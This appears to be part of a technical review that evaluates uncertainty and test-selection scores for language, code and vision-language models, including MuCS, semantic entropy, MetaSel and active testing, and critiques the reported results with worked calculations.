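*Evaluation and Improvement of Test Selection for Large Language Models*, by Quan, Wen and colleagues, was the first study of whether test selection methods work on language models. It used four classification tasks: detecting duplicated code, sorting programming problems by type, judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news articles by topic. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder that newer models have since overtaken. Quan and colleagues prompted the models to output their confidence.

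The models' stated confidences were poor. On duplicated code, DeepSeek-Coder was 69.4% accurate but had an average confidence of 94.6%. GPT-3.5's confidences on that task fell into only four narrow ranges, so many inputs were tied.

Quan and colleagues built MuCS to spread the confidences out. It makes ten altered copies of each prompt, for example by swapping two words, replacing a word with a synonym or adding an unused variable to code. It then averages the model's confidences over the copies and computes the usual score. The table shows test relative coverage, averaged over 11 model-task combinations and over budgets from 10% to 90% of the test set.

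| Method | Original prompt | With MuCS |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.573 | – |
| Margin | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Max-softmax | 0.704 | 0.764 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.693 | 0.728 |
| DeepGini | 0.692 | 0.750 |
| Variation ratio over altered prompts | – | 0.672 |

The range of budgets makes random selection look good. Once the budget exceeds the number of errors, the coverage of random selection equals the share of the test set that the tester labels. For a model with 10% errors, this coverage averages 0.5 over the whole range. The figures are of little use to a tester who can label only 2% of the inputs.

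Margin's lead on the original prompts is also uncertain, because about four-fifths of its average advantage over max-softmax comes from two of the 11 cases. One is GPT-4 on duplicated code, where margin scored 0.678 and max-softmax 0.542. That task has two classes, so margin and max-softmax must rank inputs identically apart from ties, and the gap reflects either how the software ordered tied inputs or an error in the code. The test sets for the GPT models were also small. GPT-4 made only 15 errors on the film reviews, so finding one more of them changes coverage by 0.07.

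MuCS improved coverage in 52 of 71 comparisons. The largest gain, 70.53%, was for ATS on film reviews with GPT-3.5, where coverage rose from 0.461, which is below the 0.518 for random selection, to 0.786. Averaged over all cases, MuCS raised coverage by 8.6% for max-softmax and 0.1% for margin. The best result with MuCS is 0.03 above the best without it, and MuCS requires ten more model runs per input. Disagreement between the altered prompts ranked errors worse than the averaged confidence did, as with dropout and ensembles on images.

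### UncertaintyZoo: 29 scores on vulnerable code

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *UncertaintyZoo*, collected 29 uncertainty scores in one software package and tested them on two models that detect security flaws in code, a two-class task. They fine-tuned CodeBERT for the task but used ChatGLM3, a general language model, without fine-tuning it. They measured the Pearson correlation between each score and whether the model's answer was right.

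| Score | CodeBERT | ChatGLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DeepGini | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Max-softmax | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Variance over dropout passes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information | −0.00 | −0.01 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that scores based on token probabilities work well for fine-tuned classifiers. The top row shows the kind of result that supports this conclusion, but they describe its score as comparing the model's probabilities with the correct labels. With two classes, the correct label has a probability above one half exactly when the answer is right, so a high correlation is almost automatic. Because the score requires the correct labels, a tester cannot use it to decide which inputs to label.

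The scores that need no labels did poorly. If these scores follow roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 for any error rate between 30% and 50%. They did no worse on ChatGLM3 than on CodeBERT, so there is little reason from this experiment to think that fine-tuning made them reliable. The three softmax scores must rank inputs identically here, so their correlations differ only because Pearson correlation depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

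### Testing a fine-tuned model against its original

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, and MetaSel predicts the fine-tuned model's errors by comparing it with the original. For each input, it uses both models' logits, the differences between those logits, whether the models predict the same class, and a measure of how typical the input is of each model's training data.

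Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report improvements of 28% to 56%, measured as shares of the remaining gap to perfect coverage. Raising coverage from 0.80 to 0.86, for example, counts as a 30% improvement, although the tester finds only 7.5% more errors. At a medium level of shift and a budget of 1% of the test set, MetaSel closed an average of 30% of the gap left by the best competing method.

A method by Demir and colleagues was the most frequent runner-up, placing second in 43 of the 92 combinations of data and budget at that level of shift. It combines the tested network's own uncertainty with the number of ensemble members that disagree with the network's answer. A plain softmax score came second in six combinations, all on handwritten digits. This supports the earlier argument that an ensemble should judge the fixed network's answer.

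The MetaSel study tested only image classifiers, on artificially corrupted images. MetaSel's main inputs are available for any classifier, so a tester could try it on a fine-tuned language model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, but these experiments do not show how well it would work there. MetaSel also needs labelled examples of the new task; the study used between 6,000 and 20,000 for fine-tuning.

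### Vision-language models under shift

Max-softmax predicts CLIP's errors reasonably well. It outperformed entropy on all five image sets in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025). With a small version of CLIP on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.807 for max-softmax and 0.783 for entropy. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet reached 0.878 in Shin and Kim's experiments. On satellite photographs, CLIP's max-softmax AUROC was only 0.633.

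Both recent methods for improving on this look at where an image lies among other images:

- Lin and colleagues compress the image embeddings to 128 numbers and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using labelled images. They average the max-softmax value with a measure of how well the new image fits its predicted class.
- Zhou and colleagues also fit a distribution to each class, then train a small network to predict errors from the image and its position. Their method, DDA-UQ, keeps updating the distributions with unlabelled test images.

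The first table gives Zhou and colleagues' AUROCs for predicting errors. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. ViLU is an earlier method that also trains a network to predict errors but does not update it.

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.721 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.705 |
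| ViLU | 0.895 | 0.782 | 0.734 |
| DDA-UQ | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.863 |

ViLU's large lead over max-softmax on ordinary images almost disappeared under distribution shift. A drop in accuracy does not explain this, because CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R (74.3%) than on ImageNet (66.7%). DDA-UQ's lead over max-softmax grew under shift, from 0.116 on ImageNet to 0.122 on ImageNet-R and 0.142 on ImageNet-C. But two other baselines in the published table have identical results on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, which looks like a copying error. Someone should rerun the comparison before testers rely on the size of the gap.

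Lin and colleagues tested a larger CLIP model on ImageNet-C and two other shifted sets. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected set of photographs similar to ImageNet's, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for networks to classify.

| Score | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.761 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.748 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.862 | 0.825 | 0.688 |

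Their method was better under mild shift, slightly better on corrupted images and clearly worse on the hard photographs. A method that learns what a class normally looks like can mislead a tester when correctly classified inputs no longer look normal. Max-softmax does not use training images, and its AUROC fell less on the hard set.

### Free-form answers: wording and meaning

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of classes, but testers can still compute softmax entropy at each token and take the average or maximum over the answer. This needs only one run of the model. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy Deep Learning*, a July 2026 survey, points out that many sentences can express the same meaning, so token probabilities mix variation in wording with real uncertainty about the answer.

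Suppose a tester asks a language model which gas plants absorb and samples ten answers. Four are "carbon dioxide", three are "CO2", two are "It is carbon dioxide" and one is "oxygen". The entropy over the four different strings is 1.28 nats, which suggests that the model is very uncertain, even though nine of the ten answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first:

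1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Use a second model to check whether each answer implies the other, and put two answers in the same group only if the implication holds both ways.
3. Estimate each group's probability, either from the share of answers in it or from the probabilities that the model gave those answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the example the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. The difference has an exact interpretation. If P_k is the probability of group k, then

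entropy over strings = entropy over meanings + Σ_k P_k × (entropy of the wording within group k)

The wording term here is 0.9 × 1.06 = 0.95, which accounts for the rest of the 1.28. It doesn't help the tester judge whether the answer is right.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten sampled answers are "oxygen", the entropy is zero whether or not that is correct. Deep ensembles have the same problem when their members share a mistake, and sampling one model offers even less protection because every answer comes from the same weights.

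Answer length is another problem, because the probability of a whole answer (sequence probability) is the product of its token probabilities. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a 2026 comparison, tested the Llama 2 language model on four tasks. Sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.48 to 0.59. The number of tokens in the answer reached 0.75 and 0.87 on two of the tasks, higher than either score. A tester should therefore compare any new score with answer length before concluding that it measures uncertainty.

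### Which score works depends on the answer and the model

The best score changes with the length of the answer. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The table gives AUROCs for some of the scores. P(true) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups. Compute is relative to producing the answer once.

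| Score | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

On short answers, token entropy nearly matches the best method with about a fifth of the computation. Sampling adds little because the models often repeat the same answer. Multiple-choice answers fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with more than five for free-form answers.

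Temperature has a large effect on entropy. The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one token and pushes the entropy towards zero, so Seifi and colleagues ran them again at temperature 1 to get a usable score. Longer answers need this second run because a different token early on changes every later step. For a one-token answer, a tester who has the logits can rescale them instead of running the model again.

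P(true) improved with model size. For models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, it reached 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy. Seifi and colleagues also tried using token entropy for short answers and P(true) for the rest. This combination averaged 0.74 over all the benchmarks, the same as kernel language entropy, at 2× compute.

None of these scores is reliable enough for a user to accept answers without checking them. With kernel language entropy, a user could accept 46% of answers while keeping the error rate among them at 20% or less. A perfect ranking would allow about 76%, given the models' average accuracy of 61%.

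The model matters as much as the length. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods, and the table shows AUROCs for three of them on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions with short answers. EigV also samples several answers and scores how similar they are to each other.

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
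| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Ou and colleagues conclude that EigV and a closely related method consistently beat the others, but their results for Qwen3-4B contradict this. Results also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy was at chance (0.51) when Qwen3-4B gave only a final answer. With written reasoning, semantic entropy reached 0.74 and EigV reached 0.88 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On programming problems, the average ranking was slightly worse with reasoning. A tester with a new model should therefore label a small sample and compare a few scores on it.

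These comparisons cover only open-weight models and older commercial ones, so it is unknown which score would do best on the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Using the scores to estimate accuracy

Labelling only the most uncertain inputs gives a biased estimate of accuracy for language models too. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (May 2026) shows how an uncertainty score can still reduce the number of labels. The method computes semantic entropy with a second model, groups the test inputs by that score, and labels a random sample from every group. It then weights each result based on how likely the input was to be chosen, which removes the bias.

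The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the errors in it. For right-or-wrong answers with error rate e, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), which is largest when e is one half. If two groups of equal size have error rates of 5% and 50%, the second should get about 70% of the labels. A group with an error rate of 95% should get the same number of labels as an equally large group at 5%, although a tester looking for errors would label it first. The true error rates are unknown before labelling, so the method has to approximate them from the second model's answers.
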